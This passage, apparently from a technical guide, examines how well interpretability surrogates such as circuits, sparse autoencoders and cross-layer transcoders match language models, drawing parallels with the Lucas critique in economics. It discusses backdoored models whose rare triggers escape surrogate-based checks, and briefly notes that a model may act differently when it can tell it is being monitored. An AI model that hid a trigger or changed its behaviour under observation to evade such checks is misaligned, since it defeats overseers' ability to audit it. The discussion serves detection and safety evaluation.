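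The withheld region should differ from the fitting data in the same way that the cases expected in use do. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns against confusing two tests of an autoencoder's features, one with artificial points unlike any real image and one with real images from a new class. A feature can correctly ignore the artificial points while detecting only part of a new concept.

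### Simplified models of a bracket-matching network

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues ran the founding experiment of this kind for neural networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained small transformers on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict each closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. They were scored only on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

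The networks had two layers. The first appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the matching opening bracket. Attention does this by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and the better the match, the more attention the earlier position receives. Here, each query and key is a list of 32 numbers.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

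- Projection keeps only the few directions in which queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training sequences.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical ones, computed from the same sequences.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the best match, and needs no data to construct.

They compared the simplified and original networks on test sets of 20,000 sequences each, and split the unseen structures into a shorter and a longer set.

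| Test set | What is new | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the types of bracket | 100% |
| Unseen structures | The order of opening and closing brackets | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% |

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the projected network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the seen structures. On unseen structures, the original was still almost always correct, but the projected network agreed with it considerably less often. Clustering gave the same pattern. Someone who tested only seen structures would have concluded that the other 28 dimensions hardly mattered.

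On unseen structures, the simplified networks tended to attend to a bracket that came too early and was off by an even number of depth levels. This suggests that they kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but lost some of the detail that separates one even depth from another. On deeper nesting, a projection to eight dimensions got some cases wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The original may use extra directions for these depths, which a projection fitted to shallower sequences would drop.

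### Errors in both directions

One-hot attention matched the original model closely on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original model often gave the correct bracket the most attention but also gave some to other brackets, and one-hot attention removed this interference.

A surrogate can therefore generalise worse or better than its target. If it generalises worse, an evaluator may wrongly conclude that the target could not carry out a harmful task in an unfamiliar setting. If it generalises better, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that a safeguard will keep working there. Outside the fitted data, nobody knows in advance which way to correct or by how much, so a fixed shift like the one Airbus added to its braking distances may not be enough.

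Sparse autoencoders also give mixed results. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that their features generalised better than the original image representations, except for a ResNet, where they generalised worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested language-model features on eight datasets with changes such as a new language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers built on the features often generalised worse than plain logistic regression. Both studies measured task accuracy, which is related to agreement with the network but distinct from it.

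### The follow-up on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained these on Java functions with up to three levels of nesting. They then used projection to simplify the attention heads, the separate attention units in each layer, one at a time. They measured agreement only where the original model's prediction was correct.

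The surrogate's agreement with the original model was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It did not fall on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because surrounding code written by people gives other clues to the right bracket. The gap between Java and the other languages was small for spaces and keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function. For these repeated words, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language. That head appeared to find an earlier occurrence of the same text and copy what followed it.

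These networks are small, and the experiments simplified only one part at a time. Simplifying several parts at once could produce larger gaps. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might narrow the gaps, but perhaps not close them. Projection keeps the directions with the most variation, so it can discard a weak but important signal even when the data include it.

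### Circuits on variants of the same task

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a task. To use it as a surrogate, they run the network with everything outside the circuit disabled, often by substituting values from a different prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether such circuits work on other versions of their own task. Their score is

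faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and "empty" means that every component is disabled. A score of 1 matches the full network, and 0 is no better than an empty circuit.

In one study, researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant on up to three language models. They then took 136 pairs of variants and swapped the circuits within each pair. In 43 pairs both circuits worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

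One task gives a list of objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. On Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for positions further apart transferred less well and overlapped less. On another task, completing a repeated sequence, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variations.

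Fitting a circuit to a mixture of examples increases its coverage but can make it harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues fitted one circuit to an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions on the model Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the specialised circuit for each task. But 70% of its connections appeared in only one of the specialised circuits, so it combined two largely different mechanisms, which was not apparent from its high scores.

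*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, that a circuit can depend on accidental features of the examples used to find it. For example, a circuit found from photographs of crocodiles on land may do badly on crocodiles in water. The paper's method repeats the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components it selects consistently. This raised accuracy on shifted images by up to 56%. The accompanying proof shows that the selections stay the same if someone changes a few examples, but it doesn't cover the gain in accuracy.

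### Sparse autoencoders on new kinds of text

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured how much of the variation in a model's activations a sparse autoencoder reproduces on different kinds of text. They trained one for Qwen2.5-7B on educational web pages and tested a published one for Llama-3.1-8B. For each specialised kind of text, they trained a small second autoencoder to predict what the original had missed.

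| Text | Qwen | Qwen with second autoencoder | Llama | Llama with second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 | 0.672 | 0.671–0.676 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |

The Qwen autoencoder's score fell by more than a third on Russian text, while the Llama autoencoder's score barely changed, so a result for one surrogate can't be assumed to hold for another. The second autoencoder recovered much of the loss and left the score on general text almost unchanged. Retraining the whole Qwen autoencoder on the debates instead raised its score on them to 0.850 but cut its score on general text to 0.515.

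### Searching for disagreement

A held-out region tests a weakness that someone has already thought of. An active search looks for others by running the surrogate and the target on many inputs and examining those on which they differ most. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits:

- The name circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to".
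- The code circuit predicts the next item in a description of a function's parameters.
- The year circuit completes a date range with a later year.

For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others, which supplied the values for disabled components. The resulting million combinations were more varied than those in the original data. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

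| Circuit | Mean disagreement | 99th percentile | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the name circuit's worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that some part of the network outside the circuit becomes active in romantic contexts. For the code circuit, seven of the ten worst cases took their replacement values from the same prompt. The year circuit held up better, since its most likely answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

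Anyone can confirm a disagreement found this way by rerunning both systems, so it needs no statistical argument. A failure to find one depends on where people searched. The name prompts used only eight objects, so the search could reveal the problem with kisses but not a problem with a ninth object. A search for disagreement also misses inputs where the surrogate and target agree for different reasons.

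A proof can replace the search within a small region, though it covers only that region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verification program to prove that a circuit stays within a set tolerance of an image network for every input close to chosen examples. Circuits found by sampling could stop agreeing with the network after extremely small changes to the input.

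### Rare triggers

The hardest target to cover is one that behaves differently on a rare trigger. A model with a backdoor, for example, acts normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that standard test sets may not contain the trigger, so routine assessment can miss the behaviour.

Two models can be identical except that one has a backdoor whose components stay inactive without the trigger. On data without the trigger, every activation is the same in both models. Any method that fits a surrogate to those activations gives the same result for both, however much of this data it uses, so a surrogate that is perfect for the clean model can be dangerously wrong for the backdoored one.

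Blind search is impractical if the trigger is long enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. Testing them all at a million a second would take about ten billion years. A guided search does better only if part of the trigger has part of the effect, because otherwise four correct tokens score no better than none.

Real backdoors may leave more traces, because the training that installs one changes the model's weights. Researchers with an earlier, trusted version can compare its activations with the current model's. This comparison could reveal a backdoor even to researchers who don't have the trigger, if the training also changed how the model processes ordinary text.

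Detecting a trigger is much easier once researchers have examples of it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoored language model, Gaperon-8B, and found that individual autoencoder features often distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, especially when the autoencoder's training data included extra triggered examples. This measures how well a feature recognises a known trigger, but not how likely researchers are to discover an unknown one. A feature's ability to detect the trigger was also a poor guide to whether it caused the behaviour, since some features responded to the trigger but gave researchers no useful control over the behaviour.

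Even data that include the trigger may not be enough, because the usual methods of finding circuits average each connection's importance over all examples. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts contain the trigger. A connection with an importance of 1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.001, so it ranks below one with an importance of 0.01 on every prompt. The stability guarantee that Anani and colleagues prove has a similar drawback. If it covers five changes, adding five prompts with the trigger cannot add a component to the circuit that the method has certified as outside it.

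To remedy this, Rai and colleagues group examples by which connections matter for each example, then find a circuit for each group. The grouping largely separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In the other pairs, its circuits did not consistently reveal more structure than circuits from random groups.

Another option is to monitor the surrogate's reconstruction error while the model is in use. This could flag a trigger that nobody had anticipated, but only if the trigger pushes the activations in directions the surrogate reproduces badly.

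## Check that the surrogate survives a change in the system

The target system can change after people fit a surrogate to it. For example, a hospital might install dampers, a government might raise a tax, or a company might fine-tune a language model (train it further on new examples). How well the surrogate matched the old system may then be a poor guide to how well it matches the new one.

If the change is small, the old surrogate may still be good enough, because

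|new target − surrogate| ≤ |old target − surrogate| + |new target − old target|

In the hospital example, the safety margin was 20 millimetres and the approximation error was at most 15. The safety argument therefore still holds after any renovation that changes the sway by less than 5 millimetres. Often, though, people want to use the surrogate to predict the effect of a change, so they don't know the size of that effect in advance. Economists have this problem whenever a government asks them what a new policy will do.

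### Reduced-form and structural models

A reduced-form model relates an outcome directly to the things that influence it, without describing the decisions in between. The fuel-tax regression is an example, since it predicts fuel sales from prices and incomes. A structural model describes those decisions in terms of what a trip is worth to a driver, what a more efficient car costs, and what fuel price the driver expects next year. Economists use structural models to estimate quantities that should stay the same when the policy changes, such as the value of a trip.

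A regression and a structural model can fit the same fuel sales data equally well but disagree about the effect of a new tax. Suppose past price rises came from oil shortages that drivers expected to end, so most waited for prices to fall. A permanent tax gives them a reason to buy a more efficient car or move closer to work, so sales may fall further than the regression predicts. The structural model could predict this, but only if it describes drivers correctly, and it needs more assumptions than the regression.

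### The Lucas critique

Lucas (1976) generalized this worry in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Economic models consist largely of people's decision rules, such as how much of their income they spend. Sensible decision rules depend on what people expect, and expectations depend on policy. A new policy therefore changes the rules that the model treats as fixed.

One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. The main forecasting models of the time implied that a government could have permanently higher output if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Suppose that the true relation, a simple case of one of Lucas's equations, is

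output gap = 2 × (inflation − expected inflation)

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. For years, inflation has varied around 2% and everyone has expected 2%.

| Inflation | Output gap if people expect 2% | Output gap if people expect 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2 | −8 |
| 2% | 0 | −6 |
| 3% | +2 | −4 |
| 5% | +6 | 0 |

An economist who fits a line to those years gets a slope of 2 and an intercept of −4, with a perfect fit. The line predicts that 5% inflation will raise output by 6%. If the government raises inflation to 5%, output rises by 6% at first, because people still expect 2%. Once they expect 5%, the gain is 2 × (5 − 5), or zero. Going back to 2% inflation would then push output 6% below normal until expectations fell again.

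While expectations stayed at 2%, a model in which output depends on inflation alone made exactly the same predictions as the true model. More data from those years would therefore not have exposed the mistake, and neither would a test on any of those years left out of the fitting.

In this example only the intercept moves, from −4 to −10. In Lucas's full model the slope depends on policy too. Each firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its own price rises, the firm can't tell whether demand has shifted towards its product, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which is not. This gives

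slope = b × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where b is how strongly firms respond to a price rise they believe is special to their product, τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If b is 4 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 2. If a more erratic policy makes σ² four times as large, firms attribute most price rises to general inflation, and the slope falls to 0.8.

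The errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if it were permanent, but governments wanted to use it as a temporary stimulus. A firm that expects the credit to end has an extra reason to invest now. Lucas calculated that if the credit lasted a year on average and returned after an average of five, it would raise firms' desired capital stock by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted. The ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

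Forecasters kept their models accurate by refitting them often and by shifting the intercept after a run of errors. In the Phillips curve example, they would soon have moved the intercept from −4 towards −10, and their short-term forecasts would have recovered. Lucas accepted that such forecasts were good but argued that their record was no evidence about the effects of a new policy. He thought economists could predict the response to a stable, well-understood rule by using a structural model, which estimates how people's decisions vary with policy. If a government changes course without explanation, people find out gradually and unpredictably, and a structural model may fail too.

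### When part of the structure is enough

Lucas acknowledged that Jacob Marschak had anticipated much of the argument. In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction*, Marschak (1953) also pointed out that many policy questions require only some combination of the structural quantities, and that the planned change determines which. Economists now call this Marschak's maxim, and it limits how far the argument applies. If drivers respond the same way to a change in the pump price, whatever caused it, a ministry needs only that response to predict fuel sales after a tax rise, not how much of the fall comes from shorter trips and how much from smaller cars.

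Raj Chetty (2009) developed this into a method in *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis*. A sufficient statistic here is a measurable response that is enough to calculate a policy's effect on people's welfare, even if several structural models are consistent with it. Suppose the fuel tax is 50 cents a litre, and raising it by 1 cent cuts sales by 10 million litres. Drivers who give up a litre valued it at roughly its price including tax, and supplying it would have cost 50 cents less than that. The loss is therefore about 50 cents a litre, or $5 million, before counting any benefit from cleaner air. The calculation is the same whether drivers stayed at home or changed cars.

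The shortcut works best for small changes. If the government triples the tax, each extra cent may not have the effect measured at 50 cents, so the ministry needs new measurements or a structural model to extrapolate.

Keynesian economists of the 1970s and 1980s rejected the Lucas critique as a general principle and used econometric tests to check whether it mattered in practice, according to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. They also tested the demand for money in the United Kingdom for super exogeneity, which means that a relation stays the same even when the process behind its inputs changes, and concluded that the critique did not apply. They report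 that many other studies reached the same conclusion about other relations.

This is good evidence that fitted relations often survive the kinds of policy change that governments have made, but weaker evidence about larger changes. Lucas's argument also implies that a fitted relation will change little when people don't notice a new policy or don't expect it to affect them, so a relation may survive several minor policy changes and then fail after a major one.

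### A forecast tested against an experiment

The most direct test is to predict the effect of a change using only data from before it, then compare the prediction with the result of an experiment. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) did this in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. The programme, PROGRESA, paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments first and 186 to wait, so the difference between the two groups measured the effect.

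Todd and Wolpin built a structural model of how parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted it only to families who had not received the subsidy. They could still estimate how parents would respond to the subsidy because children's wages varied. A family gives up a child's wage by sending the child to school, so a subsidy affects the choice much as a lower wage would. The model's predictions tracked the effects measured in the experiment.

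They then used the model to compare untried subsidies. It predicted that a different schedule of payments would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment makes this forecast more credible but did not test it directly. Using the model to predict the effects of a schedule close to the real one is safer than using it for a policy such as a ban on child labour, which would affect families in ways that wage differences did not show.

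### Tools, monitoring and fine-tuning

Giving a language model tools, such as a web browser, doesn't change its weights. The same input still produces the same activations, so a transcoder is still a surrogate for the same calculation, but it needs testing on the new inputs the tools supply. A claim about harm may need more work, because a model that could only recommend a bank transfer may now be able to make one.

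Monitoring is closer to Lucas's argument, because people respond to it. Suppose a company uses last year's conversations to estimate how many criminal requests a new filter will catch. Once users learn about the filter, some will reword their requests, so the estimate may no longer hold even though the model is the same. The model may also behave differently if its input reveals that someone is monitoring it. Researchers can test this by running the model with and without that information.

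Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it changes the target system. Companies usually start with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The result is called an instruction-tuned or chat model. Many published surrogates are built from base models, but most users talk to chat models.

### Fit on fine-tuned models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and tested them on the chat versions. Switching the input from ordinary text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, so most of the loss came from new inputs rather than new weights. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the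 transferred ones.

Averages like these can hide a weak layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) examined Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It reports that autoencoders from the base version worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained for that version, at every layer tested except the deepest. At that layer, inserting the base autoencoder damaged the model's predictions much more.

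The loss can also depend on the subject. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a surrogate that pairs two networks. One describes an activation in words and the other reconstructs the activation from the description. They took 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four models, each trained to conceal a secret word, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

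activation shift = (mean squared difference between old and new activations) / (variance between neutral prompts in the old model)

The table compares prompts about the secret-word game with neutral ones. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as neutral prompts typically differ from one another. The change in fit is the percentage-point change in the share of variance that the old autoencoder explained.

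| Model | Game prompts: shift | Game prompts: change in fit | Neutral prompts: shift | Neutral prompts: change in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −30.9 | 0.18 | −7.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −4.5 | 0.10 | +4.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −1.9 | 0.10 | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +10.1 | 0.09 | +9.1 |

Testing the Llama autoencoder on neutral prompts would have revealed only about a quarter of the loss that appeared on prompts about the fine-tuning subject. The activation shift is a useful early warning because researchers can compute it from the two models without running the surrogate, but it doesn't show by itself whether the surrogate still fits. Gemma-3-27B had a larger shift than Qwen, yet its surrogate lost little accuracy, and the fit of Qwen's surrogate improved.

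The amount of training matters too. The same study found no significant change after Qwen was briefly fine-tuned to sound more human in conversation. But the autoencoder was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, whose makers had trained the base model on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

Pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero to reduce the computation it needs, also changes the target. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested existing autoencoders on pruned models. For Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained share of variance was 0.011 before pruning. Removing half the weights raised it to 0.077 when the smallest weights were removed, but only to 0.024 with Wanda, a method that also considers how large each weight's input usually is. The share of weights removed is therefore a poor measure of how much worse the surrogate becomes.

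These studies can attribute the loss to the change because they include a measurement from before it. Without that measurement, a poor fit on the new model could equally mean that the autoencoder never fitted the old one well.

### Features that change their role

A surrogate can still fit well after the system changes but be wrong about what a feature does. Galichin and colleagues looked at the roughly one in seven tokens where the base and chat models' activations clearly differed. The autoencoder still reconstructed the chat activations well, but with different features. Of all the features active in either model at such a token, only 10 to 50% were active in both.

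Researchers ranked the autoencoder's features in Gemma-2-2B by how much more they responded to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Only five of the top 64 features were the same in the base and chat models. If a safety team used the base model to list the features that respond to harmful requests, then monitored those features in the chat model, the list would be mostly wrong, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error would give little sign of the problem.

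A feature's label is a fitted relation of the kind Lucas warned about. It describes which inputs activated the feature before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change which inputs do so, even if the feature's direction remains useful for reconstruction. Researchers therefore need to check the labels that a safety claim uses, as well as the overall fit, after fine-tuning.

### Refitting only what changed

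*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which fine-tuning changed much more. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the reasoning model was a version of it trained to reason at length before answering. When the base model's MLPs were put into the reasoning model, the hybrid chose a different next token from the reasoning model 28.5% of the time. Even a perfect transcoder of the base model's MLPs would disagree this often, because it would produce the same outputs.

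Their remedy keeps the old MLPs and adds a small transcoder to each layer, trained to supply the difference between the old MLP and the new one. With about ten features active per layer at each token, disagreement fell to 9.2%, almost as low as the 8.5% from retraining the MLPs themselves on the same data. The transcoders' features also show directly what fine-tuning changed. For example, one group of features produced words of hesitation such as "wait", and suppressing it in the real reasoning model shortened the answers. The method misses changes in attention, because the hybrid takes its attention layers from the reasoning model.

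Refitting a whole surrogate doesn't have to start from scratch either. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders and transcoders that Google researchers released for models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. For the chat models, the researchers started from the base-model versions and trained them further on the chat models' own responses, which made training faster and kept the two sets of features comparable. They did this for every chat model in the collection, even though earlier work had found that such surrogates usually transfer from base to chat models.

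### Recheck or refit

The table gives a provisional rule for language models, based on a few studies of models with at most 70 billion weights. The evidence is limited, so a large safety margin or a low-stakes use could justify less work than the table suggests, and a small margin or a high-stakes use could justify more.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New tools, instructions or monitoring, with the same weights | Recheck on the new inputs, and reconsider any assumption about how users behave |
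| Light fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to the claim | Recheck each layer, on general text and on the subject of the fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning that affects the behaviour in the claim, such as refusal | Recheck the fit and identify the relevant features again |
| Pruning | Recheck for the particular method and amount |
| Training for long reasoning, or on trillions of further tokens | Refit, or fit the difference |

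The surrogate should be refitted if a recheck shows that its error is now too large for the claim, even if the error grew only slightly. A large increase doesn't require a refit if the error is still small enough for the claim. Even after its large loss, the Llama autoencoder explained about as much variance as the Qwen autoencoder did on the original Qwen model, so anyone who had accepted the Qwen autoencoder for some purpose would have little reason to reject the Llama one on this measure alone. After a refit, any audit of choices made with the surrogate also needs to be repeated.

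Refitting the surrogate makes it match the current system again, as adjusting the intercept did for economic forecasters, but doesn't show that it can predict the effects of the next change. A company that wants to claim in advance that a planned fine-tuning will leave refusals intact needs a test like the one in Mexico. Its researchers would write down the surrogate's prediction, fine-tune a copy of the model, and compare the prediction with how often the copy refuses.

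## Build a replacement model of a language model and measure its fit

Most of the fit figures so far for transcoders and autoencoders are for activations at a single layer. To support a claim about how a language model answers a prompt, a surrogate must cover the whole calculation, from the first layer to the prediction of the next token.

### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues built the replacement model for their 18-layer language model from a cross-layer transcoder, in four steps:

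1. Run the original model on a large body of text, about three billion tokens for the largest version. At each layer k, record the residual stream xₖ and the MLP's output yₖ.
2. Multiply xₖ by a matrix Eₖ, the encoder, to get one number per feature. Set every number below its feature's threshold to zero. The numbers that remain are the feature activations aₖ, and nearly all of them are zero.
3. Predict each MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier layers. If the matrix Dⱼₖ holds what the features of layer j contribute to layer k, the prediction is ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ.
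4. Adjust the matrices and thresholds to make the sum of two losses as small as possible.

The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true MLP outputs, added up over the layers:

reconstruction loss = Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖²

The sparsity loss is a charge for every active feature:

sparsity loss = λ × Σ tanh(c × d × a)

The sum runs over all features in all layers. Here a is a feature's activation, d is the overall size of its contributions to the layers, and c and λ are constants the researchers choose. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty and a strongly active one adds about λ. The total is roughly λ times the number of active features. Without d, training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every contribution, which would leave the predictions unchanged.

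A larger λ leaves fewer features for a person to read but makes the predictions worse. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 of the ten million features were active per token. Its reconstruction error, measured relative to the scale of the true outputs, was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, a transcoder with 30 million features averaged 235 active features per token and had an error of 21.7%.

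Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with two million features for a model with two billion weights would take about 210 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. Training one with five million features on three times as much text, for a model with nine billion weights, would take about 3,800 hours.

### The full replacement model

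To run the full replacement model, the researchers replaced every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction and computed attention as usual. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, every layer after the first replacement receives activations that already contain errors. Because these inputs differ from the training data, the predictions may get worse, and the errors can grow from layer to layer.

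Even rare errors matter when there are many layers. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, because its first layer has none. If each replacement had an independent 4% chance of changing the predicted next token, all 17 together would leave it unchanged only 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%, of the time. Real errors are not independent, and later layers may correct some of them, but the calculation shows how replacements that each fit well can fit poorly when combined.

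Researchers can hide or expose this effect by the way they run the test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three procedures:

- Single-layer: replace one MLP and leave the rest of the model alone.
- Clean-input: replace all the MLPs, but give each replacement the activations from the original model.
- Error-propagating: replace all the MLPs, and give each replacement the activations that the earlier replacements produced.

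A surrogate that copied every MLP exactly would score about the same on all three tests. Any other surrogate's score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. The 50% agreement that Ameisen and colleagues report comes from a test that lets errors propagate.

### The local replacement model and its error terms

Because the full replacement model so often gives a different answer, Ameisen and colleagues base their explanations on a local replacement model, which they build anew for each prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, which fix how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations. They also save an error term for every layer and token:

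error term = y − ŷ

The local model reuses the saved attention patterns and scaling factors and adds the error term to each prediction:

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

The first replaced layer therefore outputs exactly what the original MLP did, so the next layer receives its original input. The same holds for every later layer, and the final probabilities match the original model's apart from rounding.

This match is not evidence of faithfulness, because it would hold even if the transcoder were useless. A transcoder that always predicted zero would have an error term equal to the whole MLP output, and the sum would still be y. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, such as a straight line that touches a curve at one point and moves away from it elsewhere. The local model may therefore respond differently from the original when someone changes an activation.

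A better guide to the transcoder's quality is how much of the work the error terms do. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how tokens, features and error terms contribute to one another and to the output, and compute two scores from it:

- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the words of the prompt, instead of starting at an error term.

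Suppose an output depends on the prompt through three steps in a row, and error terms supply 20% of the input at each step. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

Much of the gap between 0.61 and 0.37 probably comes from path length. In another example, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders, because one cross-layer feature can replace several similar features in successive layers. Shorter paths raise the replacement score even if the error at each step stays the same. They can also misrepresent the original model, which may have used the longer path.

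In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for open-source cross-layer transcoders of the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explained only 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The team trained them to reduce reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score, because training on the score directly was unstable and noisy.

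A replacement model that matches the original exactly can still have large error terms. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built local replacement models for FLUX.1 [schnell], a text-to-image generator, and traced what activated particular features. For image features, earlier features accounted for 46% of the total and error terms for 30%, which includes parts of the graph that the team cut to save computation. For text features, earlier features accounted for 84%.

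Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap, which neither score measures. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The original model continues with "Sally", probably because its attention finds the word that followed "Aunt" before. The local model's graph traces "Sally" in the output to "Sally" in the prompt, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

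### What the 50% figure measures

To test the full replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues drew prompts at random from a public collection of text and kept those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80%. They then counted how often the replacement model's most likely token matched the original model's.

The upper limit on confidence probably lowers the score by removing easy tokens, such as the end of a stock phrase. Keeping only correct predictions probably raises it by removing many tokens on which the original model was guessing. The 50% is therefore not the agreement rate on ordinary text, which can only be found by running the test again. Readers can easily miss this when other authors quote the figure, as when Barez and colleagues give it as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a public dataset.

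An agreement rate also needs a baseline. Hu and colleagues found that their base model and the reasoning model made from it chose the same next token for 60.8% of five million tokens that the reasoning model had written, because many tokens in a text are easy to predict. Neither model had been trained to imitate the other on these tokens, yet they agreed more often than Anthropic's replacement model did with its target. This comparison doesn't show which pair is more alike, because the tokens and the models were different.

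### Newer measurements and their test conditions

| Study | What the researchers replaced | Test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs of an 18-layer model | Next token, on prompts the original got right with under 80% confidence | 50% |
| Hu and colleagues | The change that reasoning training made to each MLP of a 7-billion-weight model | Next token, on text the target model had written | 90.8% |
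| Study of agent memory | All MLPs of a 0.6-billion-weight model | One token after a fixed opening, on 150 prompts | 98.7% |
| Mazur and colleagues | 32 MLPs of an image generator | Final image data, on 512 prompts | Mean similarity of 0.78 |

Hu and colleagues' surrogate scores high partly because it keeps the old MLPs and only has to supply the difference. Even with an average of one active feature per ten tokens in each layer, it matched the target on 86.4% of tokens.

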